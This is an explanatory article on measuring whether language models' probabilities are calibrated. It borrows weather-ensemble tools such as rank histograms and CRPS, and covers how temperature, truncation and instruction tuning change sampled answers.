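*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested 13 older models, including GPT-2 and early versions of OLMo, and calculated their confidence from token probabilities. Its "Brier score" compares this confidence with a figure derived from human forecasts on the website Metaculus instead of with what happened. Under the paper's formula, that figure can't exceed 73%, even when the whole crowd was certain and right, so a model that was equally certain and right would be penalized. OLMo-7B-Instruct's score of 0.38 and GPT-2 XL's 0.45 therefore can't be compared with ordinary Brier scores or used to tell whether either model's probabilities matched the frequency of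 events.

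## What can be checked when only repeated answers are available?

When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can still sample repeated answers and study them as a set. Weather services similarly produce ensembles, which are sets of forecasts of the same weather, and meteorologists have several ways to test whether an ensemble's spread matches the real uncertainty.

### How repeated answers resemble a weather ensemble

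The main ensemble of the European weather centre (ECMWF) consists of 51 forecasts for up to 15 days ahead. The control forecast starts from the centre's unaltered estimate of the current weather, according to *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page in ECMWF's user guide. The other 50 start from slightly altered estimates and use slightly altered model physics. If 20 of the 51 forecasts have rain in Paris on Thursday, the estimated chance of rain is about 39%.

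On average over many forecasts, the control is more accurate than any other single member, but like a greedy answer, it gives no estimate of uncertainty by itself.

Repeated answers differ from a weather ensemble in where their spread comes from. The alterations in ECMWF's ensemble represent possible errors in both the measurements of today's weather and the model itself. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes altered starting conditions for its AI ensemble too. Repeated answers from a language model vary only through random draws from one model, so if the model has learned something false, every draw relies on it. An evaluator could reword the question or ask several models, but would then no longer be measuring the probabilities that one model assigns to one question.

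She should also ask for related numbers in the same call. Suppose she wants the chance of more than 50 mm of rain over five days. If each answer covers all five days, she can add up the rain in each answer and count the totals above 50 mm. If she asks about each day in separate calls, she can't tell whether the model expects the wet days to come together. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate daily probabilities aren't enough to answer such questions without further assumptions.

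### Building a rank histogram

A rank histogram shows where the true value tends to fall among a set of numerical answers. With nine answers per question, the steps are:

1. Ask the model nine times for a number, such as tomorrow's highest temperature in Leeds.
2. Sort the answers from lowest to highest.
3. Once the true value is available, count the answers below it and add 1. The result is the true value's rank, from 1 to 10.
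4. Repeat this for many questions and plot how often each rank occurs.

Suppose the answers are 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 and 23 degrees, and the temperature reaches 18.4. Five answers are lower, so the rank is 6. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) choose at random among the possible ranks when the true value equals one of the answers. Ties will be common if the model answers in whole degrees and the evaluator rounds the true value.

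In a reliable ensemble, the true value behaves like one more draw. It is then equally likely to take any of the ten places, so each rank occurs about 10% of the time and the histogram is flat. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, describes the usual departures from this. The percentages below are for answers and true values that follow bell curves:

| Fault in the answers | Lowest rank | Highest rank | Shape |
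|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Half the correct spread | 24% | 24% | U-shaped |
| Twice the correct spread | 2% | 2% | Domed |
| Too low by one standard deviation | 2% | 34% | Sloped upwards |

Nine greedy answers would normally be identical. Every true value that differs from them then ranks lowest or highest, whereas only 20% of true values would do so with a reliable ensemble. The rank histogram therefore looks like severe overconfidence, even if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The evaluator has to check that sampling was on and that the answers vary, since some tuned models give the same answer repeatedly even under sampling.

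Small samples make the histogram hard to read. With 100 questions, each rank should occur about ten times, but chance typically moves that count by three, so merging neighbouring ranks helps. The questions also need to be reasonably independent. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) sets this condition for statistical tests. A hundred questions about neighbouring towns in one heat wave provide much less evidence than a hundred separate cases. Pooling can also hide faults. *EnScale* (2025), a paper on adding local detail to climate simulations, warns that opposite biases in different places can cancel out.

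Literature searches found no published language model evaluation that uses rank histograms, though one may exist. The "rank-calibration" in *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) is a different method that tests whether answers with higher uncertainty scores tend to be less correct.

### Comparing spread with error

The spread-error comparison tests whether the answers differ from one another by as much as their average differs from the truth. Suppose the model's probabilities are right and have a variance of V. The true value then varies around their centre with variance V, and the average of *n* answers varies around it with variance V/*n*. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

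V + V/*n* = V × (*n* + 1)/*n*

The average of nine answers should have a mean squared error equal to 10/9 of the answers' variance. If the variance averages 9, the error should be about 10.

Bias and too little spread can both make the error larger than the variance of the answers, though forecasters usually take a larger error as a sign of too little spread. If every answer were 2 degrees too low, the mean squared error would rise by 4. Nine identical answers have no variance, so they fail the comparison unless they are always right.

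The comparison also ignores the shape of the distribution. A model might answer "0 mm" half the time and "20 mm" half the time. The average is 10 mm, an amount it never predicts, and a single broad peak around 10 mm could have the same variance. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) allows for several peaks by estimating a range of quantiles (the values below which given shares of the answers fall) from a language model's internal activity instead of assuming a bell curve. An evaluator who has only the answers can't see that activity, but she can calculate quantiles from the answers themselves.

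### Why a flat histogram and matched spread are not enough

Meteorologists have known for decades that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, showed that an ensemble can pass both the histogram test and the spread-error test and still be badly unreliable. On average, the adjusted spread minus the error equals

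−(bias)² + excess variance − 2 × excess covariance

Excess variance is how much more one ensemble member varies from case to case than the truth does. Excess covariance is how much more closely the members vary with one another than with the truth. All three terms are zero for a reliable ensemble, but nonzero terms can also cancel each other out.

In one simulation, Dirkson and Buehner gave each of 50 members a variance of 4 and the truth a variance of 1. The covariance was 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. There was no bias, so the difference was 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, and the rank histogram over 100,000 cases was also flat. But the forecasts were far too extreme. When the ensemble predicted an unusually high value, the truth was typically among its less extreme members. The variances imply that about 21% of the members' values exceeded a level that the truth exceeded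 only 5% of the time.

Another simulation had the opposite fault, with a variance of only 0.6 among the members. The ensemble again passed both tests, but fewer than 2% of the members' values exceeded the same level. An ensemble's spread can therefore seem right even when it gives a rare outcome about a third of its proper probability.

A U-shaped histogram can also mislead. In another example, the members varied twice as much as the truth from case to case, yet the histogram was U-shaped and the spread was smaller than the error. Adding random noise to every member, as a forecaster might do in response, flattened the histogram and matched the spread to the error, but made the excess variance worse. The right correction was to halve every member's departure from the long-run average, which reduced the spread.

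Dirkson and Buehner found a similar problem in five-day summer temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States from Canada's 20-member ensemble. After they subtracted the average error at each location, the histogram was approximately flat, but a reliability diagram showed that the ensemble still forecast extreme warmth too often.

They recommend separately measuring the difference in averages, the difference in variances, and whether the members correlate with one another as strongly as with the truth. An evaluator could do this with a language model's numerical answers if the questions were comparable, such as questions about daily temperatures at one weather station. She could also draw separate histograms for cases where the model predicted high, middling and low values.

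### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numbers. For every possible temperature, the evaluator takes the share of answers at or below it and subtracts 1 if the true value was also at or below it, or 0 if it wasn't. She squares these differences and adds them up over the whole temperature scale, using an integral. For a set of answers, this gives

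CRPS = average distance from an answer to the true value − ½ × average distance between two answers

The second average includes each answer paired with itself. Lower scores are better, and they have the same units as the answers.

Suppose the answers are 10, 14 and 18 degrees, and the true value is 17. The average distance to the true value is 3.67 and the average distance between answers is 3.56. The score is the first number minus half the second, or 3.67 − 1.78 = 1.89. If all three answers were 14, the distance between them would be zero and the score would be 3, the absolute error. But if the true value were 14, the identical answers would score better, with 0 against 0.89. The comparison therefore needs many questions.

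The averages are clearer in a case where a model's probabilities are correct and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 degrees:

| What the evaluator scores | Expected CRPS, in degrees |
|---|---|
| Full distribution | 1.69 |
| Nine sampled answers | 1.88 |
| Best single answer (the median) | 2.39 |
| One sampled answer | 3.39 |

One sampled answer scores twice as badly as the full distribution, as it did with the Brier score. Nine sampled answers score one-ninth worse, though the model's probabilities are the same. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses a "fair" version of the score, which removes this penalty on average by leaving out the pairs that match an answer with itself.

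Several language-model evaluations use CRPS. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) sampled ten forecasts per case, and all three language models scored better than three specialised forecasting models that were given only the numbers. The paper suggests that language models can use accompanying text to assign probability to several plausible futures. But the language models also did better on single-forecast scores, and CRPS rewards a well-placed centre as well as a suitable spread, so the result is weak evidence about minority outcomes. *OpenEstimate* (2025) divides a language model's CRPS by that of a statistical estimate made from a small sample of real data, which gives the score a useful reference point.

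The logarithmic score works less well on repeated answers. *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026) calculates it by fitting a bell curve to the answers. Identical answers would give the curve no width, so the paper sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.001. At that minimum, the penalty for an error of one unit is about 500,000 points, and its size depends almost entirely on the minimum chosen.

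### Good scores with poor coverage

Coverage is how often the true value falls inside a range meant to contain it. If an ensemble of nine answers is reliable, the true value should fall below the lowest answer 10% of the time and above the highest 10% of the time, so the range between them should contain it 80% of the time. Evaluators can also test ranges that a model states directly. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), stated 90% ranges contained the right answer only about 63% of the time.

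A good CRPS does not ensure good coverage. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested temperature and precipitation forecasts for 2022 to 2024 from GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. AIFS-ENS is an ECMWF ensemble trained with a score based on CRPS. In most cases, the models' ranges contained the true value less often than they should have.

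Some of this may come from ensemble size. Asch and colleagues took the 5th and 95th percentiles by interpolating between members, and AIFS-ENS had only 25. Under the most common interpolation rule, even a perfect ensemble of that size would cover about 83% of outcomes instead of 90%. Asch and colleagues note that more members may help but can't remove errors in the model itself. Likewise, drawing more answers from a language model measures its probabilities more precisely but doesn't make them more accurate.

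Coverage was even worse on days when the true value was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. This is partly expected, because the days were chosen by their outcome. A perfect 90% range misses on the high side 5% of the time, and those misses fall mostly on unusually hot or wet days. So the finding doesn't by itself show how much worse the models are at forecasting extremes.

Asch and colleagues then corrected the ranges by widening them after each miss and narrowing them slightly after each hit, so that nine hits cancelled one miss. Average coverage moved almost exactly to its target, but CRPS barely changed. Someone who looked only at CRPS could easily have overlooked the original coverage problem.

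### Turning single answers into distributions

Sometimes an evaluator has only one number per question and cannot ask again. Scoring the absolute error favours a model that reports its median over one that reports its mean, even if both have the same information. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, avoid this by using the same method to turn every model's single forecasts into probability distributions.

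The method takes past forecasts and outcomes and finds the set of distributions with the best average CRPS, provided that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. That average is the model's "potential CRPS". It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model isn't penalized if its forecasts are always 5 degrees too high.

In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Gneiting and colleagues used the same information to make four sets of forecasts, including the mean, the median and the 90th percentile. The mean absolute error ranged from 5.00 for the median to 9.79 for the 90th percentile, but the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four.

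In weather forecasting, potential CRPS for ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast closely tracked the actual CRPS of its ensemble. It was slightly too favourable one day ahead and too unfavourable at seven to ten days.

The method works best with a few hundred to a few thousand cases. It measures potential skill, because it fits the distributions to the same outcomes it uses for scoring. The spread of these distributions comes from the record of past errors, not from the model's own probabilities. In the rain example, the method could only assign rain its overall frequency of 25% for each of the 1,000 "no rain" answers, whichever model gave them.

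### Answers with no natural order

Answers such as the winner of an election have no natural order, so ranking them is meaningless. The evaluator instead has to check calibration separately for each outcome, using the outcome's share of the repeated answers as its forecast probability.

Drawing only a few answers per question distorts this check. Suppose she draws ten answers to each of the 1,000 rain questions from the calibrated model, which gives rain a 40% chance on half of them and 10% on the rest. On about 177 questions, none of the answers is "rain", yet it rains on about 10.5% of those days. On about 56 questions, six answers are "rain", yet it rains on only 40% of those days. The model looks overconfident in both groups, although its probabilities are exactly right. Dirkson and Buehner note the same effect in small weather ensembles.

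The sampling noise also raises the average Brier score from 0.165 to 0.1815. The evaluator can remove this increase on average by subtracting share × (1 − share) ÷ 9 from each question's score, where share is the proportion of "rain" answers and 9 is one less than the number of draws.

A minority outcome may not appear in the draws at all. If its probability is 10%, it has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of not appearing in ten independent draws.

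| Probability of outcome | Absent from 10 draws | Absent from 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | Almost never | 6 |
| 20% | 11% | Almost never | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 |

With a limited number of calls, an evaluator can draw more answers per question or ask more questions, and the better choice depends on the purpose. One draw on each of 1,000 questions is better than ten draws on each of 100 for finding out whether a model predicts snow about as often as it snows. But the evaluator needs many draws on each question to tell which ones the model gave a higher probability of snow.

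## How do temperature and truncation change a calibration result?

Repeated answers reveal a model's own probabilities only if the system samples from them unchanged, and many systems alter them first. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, describe decoding as choosing a probability distribution over tokens and then picking a token from it. Temperature and truncation shape that distribution, so an evaluator who counts sampled answers measures the adjusted probabilities, which can differ a good deal from the model's own.

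### What temperature does to 40% and 10%

For a closed list of answers, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

A temperature of T = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The calibrated rain model gives rain a 40% chance on 500 questions and a 10% chance on another 500. The 40% becomes 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%, and the 10% becomes 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1%. Sampling one answer per question then produces "rain" about 160 times, compared with about 250 at T = 1, although it still rains 250 times.

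| Temperature | 40% becomes | 10% becomes | "Rain" answers | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.2% | 160 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 250 | 1 |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 350 | 1.40 |

A low temperature shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than larger ones. On a question with two possible outcomes, a temperature of 0.5 reduces a 40% probability to about 31% and a 10% probability to about 1.2%. In 100 draws, the outcome with a 10% probability is almost certain to appear at least once at a temperature of 1, but at 0.5 it has a 29% chance of never appearing.

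On a yes-or-no question, an evaluator who knows the temperature T can undo its effect by raising the two sampled shares to the power T and rescaling them to sum to 1. This turns 31% back into 40%. Recovering the 10% takes many more draws, because that answer appears only about once in 80 draws.

Temperature is harder to correct for in longer answers, because the system applies it to each token rather than to the whole answer. In the winter forecast, light rain had a probability of 33%, light snow 27% and no precipitation 40%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers means squaring these probabilities and rescaling them, which leaves "no precipitation" in front with 47%. Applied to each token, the same temperature raises the first word "light" from 60% to 69% and "rain" after it from 55% to 60%, so light rain leads with 41% and no precipitation falls to 31%. Karan and Du proved in *Reasoning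 with Sampling* (2025) that the two procedures differ in general. Token-level temperature favours a first word with several moderately likely continuations over one with a single very likely continuation.

High temperatures cause a different problem in free text, where they can shift most of the probability to tokens other than the listed answers. Suppose a model gives "no" 59.9% and "yes" 40% as the first token, and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 100,000 other tokens. At a temperature of 2, those other tokens together receive 88% because there are so many of them, though each is still very unlikely. The figures in the table hold only if the evaluator first excludes everything except the listed answers.

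### What truncation removes

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.

Suppose the rain model uses top-p with p at 90%. On the 40% questions, "no rain" has a probability of 60%, which is below the cutoff, so both answers stay. On the 10% questions, "no rain" reaches 90% by itself, so top-p removes "rain". Sampling then gives about 200 "rain" answers, all from the 40% questions, and a frequency bias of 0.8. Raising p to 91% would restore the roughly 50 "rain" answers missing from the 10% questions.

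Truncation sets both a 10% outcome and a 0.1% outcome to zero, so no later correction can recover their original probabilities. It still rains on 50 of the questions where the model gave rain a 10% chance, so the adjusted probabilities have an infinite logarithmic score, while the model's original probabilities score 0.50.

Top-k has no effect on a yes-or-no question unless k is 1, which makes selection greedy. With three outcomes, a k of 2 can also change the result. If the probabilities are 45% for dry weather, 35% for rain and 20% for snow, setting k to 2 raises dry weather to 56% and rain to 44%, and snow never appears.

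The settings also interact. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) lists the recommended settings for Alibaba's Qwen3 models as temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. With the rain model, top-p 0.95 alone would change nothing, because "no rain" never has more than 90%. But systems often apply the temperature first, and a temperature of 0.6 raises that 90% to 97.5%. Top-p then removes "rain" as a possible answer to all 500 of those questions. With both settings, the frequency bias is 0.67, compared with 0.72 for the temperature alone.

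### Three claims that share a name

Someone who says that a model is calibrated might mean any of these:

- The model's untouched probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.
- The sampling probabilities, after temperature and truncation, match how often the outcomes occur.
- The confidence attached to the chosen answer matches how often that answer is right.

A model can pass one test and fail another. In the table, the chosen answer is always the likeliest one.

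| Case | Untouched probabilities | Sampling probabilities | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain model at T = 0.5, confidence from untouched probabilities | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Rain model at T = 0.5, confidence from sampling probabilities | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Overconfident rain model at T = 2, confidence from sampling probabilities | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Winter model with rain and snow swapped, at T = 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

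At T = 0.5, the calibration result depends on whether confidence is measured before or after temperature is applied, even though the model, its answers and the weather are the same. "No rain" is right on 60% of one group of questions and 90% of the other. Before temperature is applied, the model's confidences are 60% and 90%, so the expected calibration error is zero. Afterward they are 69% and 99%, so the error is 0.09 and the model looks overconfident.

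The overconfident model gives rain a 31% chance on days when the true chance is 40%, and a 1.2% chance on days when it is 10%. A temperature of 2 corrects both exactly. Researchers who fit a temperature to labelled data are trying to find a correction like this one. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that people who generate text with language models more often set the temperature by hand, to control how varied the text seems. A temperature chosen that way could make calibration better or worse.

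An evaluator must also choose whether to score confidence against the model's rate of correct answers or against one sampled answer. Suppose a model answers a factual question correctly in 70% of draws. A confidence of 70% is then exactly right as a forecast of the next draw, but its average Brier score against one sampled answer, which is either right or wrong, is 0.21. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, proved that the gap between the two ways of scoring always equals the variance in whether the answers are correct, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

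Temperature also changes the accuracy that a stated confidence should match. If the question has only two possible answers and the same model is right in 70% of draws at a temperature of 1, it is right in 84% of draws at 0.5 and every time under greedy selection. A stated confidence of 70% would be accurate at a temperature of 1 but too low at 0.5 or under greedy selection.

### Experiments that changed only the readout or the decoding

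The examples so far are arithmetic. In some studies of real models, the main conclusion still held when the temperature or truncation changed, but a secondary one did not.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models what probability a speaker has in mind when using each of 14 expressions, such as "likely" and "doubtful". They attached the expressions to 60 statements that nobody could check, such as a claim about how many pets someone's boss has, and to 60 well-known facts and falsehoods. The main analysis used only the greedy answer to each question, which was a single number. For three OpenAI models, the researchers repeated the analysis using the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens.

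Their main finding was that models mixed up the speaker's view with their own, giving higher numbers when the statement was true. This survived. With the fuller probabilities, the gap between true and false statements was 11.4 percentage points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. The models' spread and accuracy were another matter:

| Model | Spread, greedy | Spread, token probabilities | Error, greedy | Error, token probabilities |
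|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 4.64 | 4.62 |
| ChatGPT | 4.62 | 9.00 | 6.80 | 6.40 |
| GPT-4o | 3.85 | 39.15 | 5.58 | 19.01 |

These figures come from the statements that nobody could check. Spread is the width of the range holding the middle half of the responses, which was 15 for people. Error is the average gap between the model's mean response and people's. GPT-4o's responses varied much less than people's when judged by greedy answers, but much more when judged by token probabilities. The choice between the two methods made almost no difference for GPT-4, because that model put nearly all its probability on one number.

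Part of GPT-4o's change may be an artefact. Belem and colleagues counted only the numbers among the top 20 tokens and put the remaining probability into a category labelled −1. If the averages included that category, it would have lowered the mean and widened the spread.

Decoding also changes the accuracy against which evaluators check confidence. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy answers with 16 to 128 sampled runs on seven benchmarks, using a temperature of 1 and no truncation. These are some of the scores:

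| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Average sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Llama 3 8B | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | GPT-4 Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2 7B | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | GPT-4 Turbo | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | Llama 3 8B | 47.8 | 50.7 |

Greedy selection scored higher than sampling on most benchmarks. The main exception was AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests, where sampling scored higher for six of the seven models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, the ranking of two models depended on the method: Qwen2 7B led Llama 3 8B by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy answers but trailed by 16.1 to 18.4 with sampled ones.

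Song and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but the consequence is easy to work out. If Qwen2 7B had an average confidence of 78% on GSM8K, it would look 5.5 points underconfident against its greedy accuracy and 6 points overconfident against its sampled accuracy. The difference can be far larger on a single question. In one problem about the cost of karate classes, the model's greedy answer was correct, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. (The greedy answer reached the right number by subtracting dollars from classes.)

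These models date from 2024, and GPT-4 Turbo had smaller gaps than most, so the gaps may differ in size for models from late 2026.

In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) fed models correct solutions one token at a time and recorded where each model ranked the actual next token. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, when the top-ranked token had a probability above 80%, it matched the actual next token 90.7% of the time, and the second-ranked token matched 3.9% of the time.

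The researchers used such figures to cut off token ranks that were rarely right. With the smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B, they drew 32 answers to each GSM8K problem and took the most common one. Accuracy rose from 38.6% without truncation to 47.1% with it. A simpler cut-off that ignored these figures reached 46.6%, so most of the gain came from removing unlikely tokens rather than from using the figures to choose which ones to remove.

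That is good evidence for truncating when the aim is one correct answer, but it doesn't show that the deleted probabilities were wrong. When the top token has over 80%, the second must have less than 20%. If the second token's average probability was 3.9%, being right 3.9% of the time is perfect calibration. The test also counts a token as wrong if it begins an equally good solution in different words. Li and colleagues specify that anyone who uses a temperature or other adjustment should calculate calibration from the final probabilities, so their test measures the calibration of the probabilities used for sampling.

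Uncertainty results can differ even between two selection rules that involve no randomness. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested whether a low probability for the whole output identified bad answers, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. Averaged over seven measures, a version of Llama 3 8B scored 23.6 with greedy selection, 14.0 with beam search and −19.1 with a method that contrasts the model's scores with those of a smaller model. The test measured ranking rather than calibration, and the outputs changed along with their scores.

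In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of clinical question answering, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 had little effect on how models ranked by accuracy or on the calibration of their uncertainty estimates. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-70B, whose accuracy and calibration both got worse.

A change of temperature can also improve one measure and worsen another. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how unpredictable a model's own text is with how well the model predicts human text. Lowering the temperature from 1 towards 0.8 made the generated text more predictable, and some setting always made the two measures match. But the lower temperature also worsened the logarithmic score on human text. Reporting only the first result would present less accurate probabilities as an improvement.

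### Errors of order and errors of shape

If changing the temperature doesn't fix a model's sampled answers, the fault may lie in how it ranks the answers or in how it divides probability among them. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these faults in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, a study of 14 models. A model has an order error if it ranks an invalid token above a valid one. It has a shape error if it divides probability wrongly among valid tokens, and the study's standard is that each token's share should be proportional to the number of valid answers it can lead to.

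Raising the temperature and cutting off unlikely answers can make minority outcomes appear more often without adding nonsense, but only if the model ranks those outcomes above the nonsense. Suppose a model gives "dry" 97%, "rain" 2%, "snow" 0.9% and a nonsense word 0.1%. A system that kept only the top three answers and raised the temperature could produce "rain" and "snow" more often without ever producing the nonsense word. If the nonsense word ranked above "snow", any cut-off that kept "snow" would also keep the nonsense word.

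To tell these errors apart, the researchers chose tasks with a known set of valid answers. In one, Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state. At each step, they set the decoder to keep only as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones. With a suitable temperature, the model produced only valid states and covered them evenly. It had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the ordinary cut-offs had failed because they didn't match the number of valid tokens. When models had to produce random digits with a limit on their sum, the same method wasn't enough, which points to order errors.

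The results for stories were less clear. The researchers forced Qwen3.5 35B to continue from "In" with tokens far down its ranking, let it finish each story greedily and had a compressed version of the same model grade the results. The token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", led to a story with full marks, while the token ranked 508th, a Chinese word, led to one that scored 5 out of 10. The grader agreed with human judgements about 81% of the time, so some of these grades will be wrong.

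The losses compound over a long answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved, under simplified assumptions that include a perfect order, that a decoder that uses only temperature to avoid nearly all invalid answers loses at least about half its variety at every step with a real choice. After ten such steps, it would cover the equivalent of at most about one in a thousand valid answers.

Experiments with other settings fit this account. *The Illusion of Stochasticity* asked models for random numbers from a bell curve while varying temperature, top-p and top-k. Even the best match had a p-value of about 7 in 100 million, so chance can't plausibly explain the mismatch. Much higher temperatures brought the numbers closer to the target but produced many unusable answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts,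 and none produced both valid answers and correct proportions as well as further training did.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* treats all valid answers as equally desirable. Its appendix acknowledges that "calibration" in the paper doesn't mean agreement between probabilities and frequencies. The paper's standard suits a request for a random state but not a weather forecast, where the probabilities should match how often each outcome occurs. A model that correctly gave dry weather 60%, rain 35% and snow 5% would have a shape error by this standard.

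### What a calibration report has to state

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) puts the general point strongly: choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. The network is the same, but a calibration score belongs to the network together with its settings. For readers to interpret the score, a report needs to state:

- **The event.** This could be that it rains, that the chosen answer is correct, or that a new draw would be correct.
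- **The readout.** The evaluator may have used token probabilities, repeated sampling or a stated number. For token probabilities, the report should say whether she read them before or after temperature and truncation.
- **The settings.** These include the temperature, top-k, top-p and the number of draws. If a company doesn't disclose its product's settings, the report should say that the result describes the product's answers and may not describe the model's own probabilities.
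- **The answer rule.** Accuracy and confidence should come from the same rule, or the report should explain why they don't.
- **The outcomes and the measure.** A score for the top answer alone doesn't test the minority outcomes. Some papers also use "calibration" for a test of ranking, as *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) does.
- **The remainder.** The evaluator may have discarded invalid answers and probability outside the listed options, rescaled the rest, or counted the remainder as a category of its own.
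- **The prompt.** In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), models without instruction training were calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned first.

For the rain model, "well calibrated" would become something like "On 1,000 questions, the model's probability of 'rain' matched how often it rained. This probability came from the token probabilities before any adjustment, rescaled so that the two answers summed to 1. Answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 predicted rain 36% less often than it occurred."

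## Does sampling bring minority outcomes back?

Sampling can bring back minority outcomes only if the model still gives them enough probability to be drawn. If a model's token probabilities give rain one chance in a million, a hundred draws will almost certainly all be "no rain", the same answer greedy selection gives. Several recent experiments suggest that training a language model to be an assistant often pushes minority outcomes towards such tiny probabilities, at least when someone asks for a random choice.

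### A 70/30 split that never appears

When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for a 70/30 split between options A and B, all 200 answers were A, even though they sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation. When they reversed the ratio, all 200 were B. So the model responded to the ratio, but only by picking the likelier option. Another prompt specified 1 half the time, 5 the other half, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model wrote "1" every time, which followed the exclusion but not the even split.

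The researchers scored the results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's actual and requested shares. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. If all 200 answers are A when the requested split is 70/30, the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30.

Over five tasks (a fair coin, a 70/30 split and three ways of dividing probability among five numbers), gpt-4o averaged 0.52. Always giving the most likely option, or one of those tied for it, would score 0.54. A perfect sampler would score about 0.04 rather than 0, because 200 random draws rarely match the target exactly. Sampling from gpt-4o therefore scored almost the same as greedy selection would.

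Seven other prompts helped little. In some, the researchers told the model how lopsided its earlier answers had been, and in another they showed it 20 well-balanced examples. The best of the seven reached 0.43. In one prompt, they told the model to pick a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7, a procedure that works with any real source of randomness. On the 70/30 task the model's numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the procedure always led to A.

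The model did much better at describing the split, with an average distance of 0.03 whether it wrote out the probabilities or listed 20 sample answers in a single call. This is a weak test of knowledge, because the prompt gave the proportions and the model only had to repeat them. The listed answers also weren't independent draws. They came in nearly the same order in each list, and when the researchers asked for a list of one, the model went back to giving the same answer every time.

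The token probabilities explain why sampling failed. On the 70/30 task, A was about 2.5 million times as likely as B. With no ratio in the prompt, A had been about 665 times as likely, so asking for 30% B made B even less likely. A temperature of about 17 would restore the split, but OpenAI caps temperature at 2, and the other tasks would need different temperatures.

### Which stage of training narrows the probabilities?

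Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues ran the five tasks on both versions of three open models:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were far from perfect samplers, but they did produce minority outcomes. The tuned Qwen model got exactly the score that greedy selection would get. The one clear exception to the pattern was Llama on the 70/30 split, where tuning improved the score from 0.15 to 0.02.

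The OLMo-2 series shows the change step by step because its developer released a version from every training stage. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the distance rose from 0.236 in the base version to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show how much any one kind of training would increase the distance by itself.

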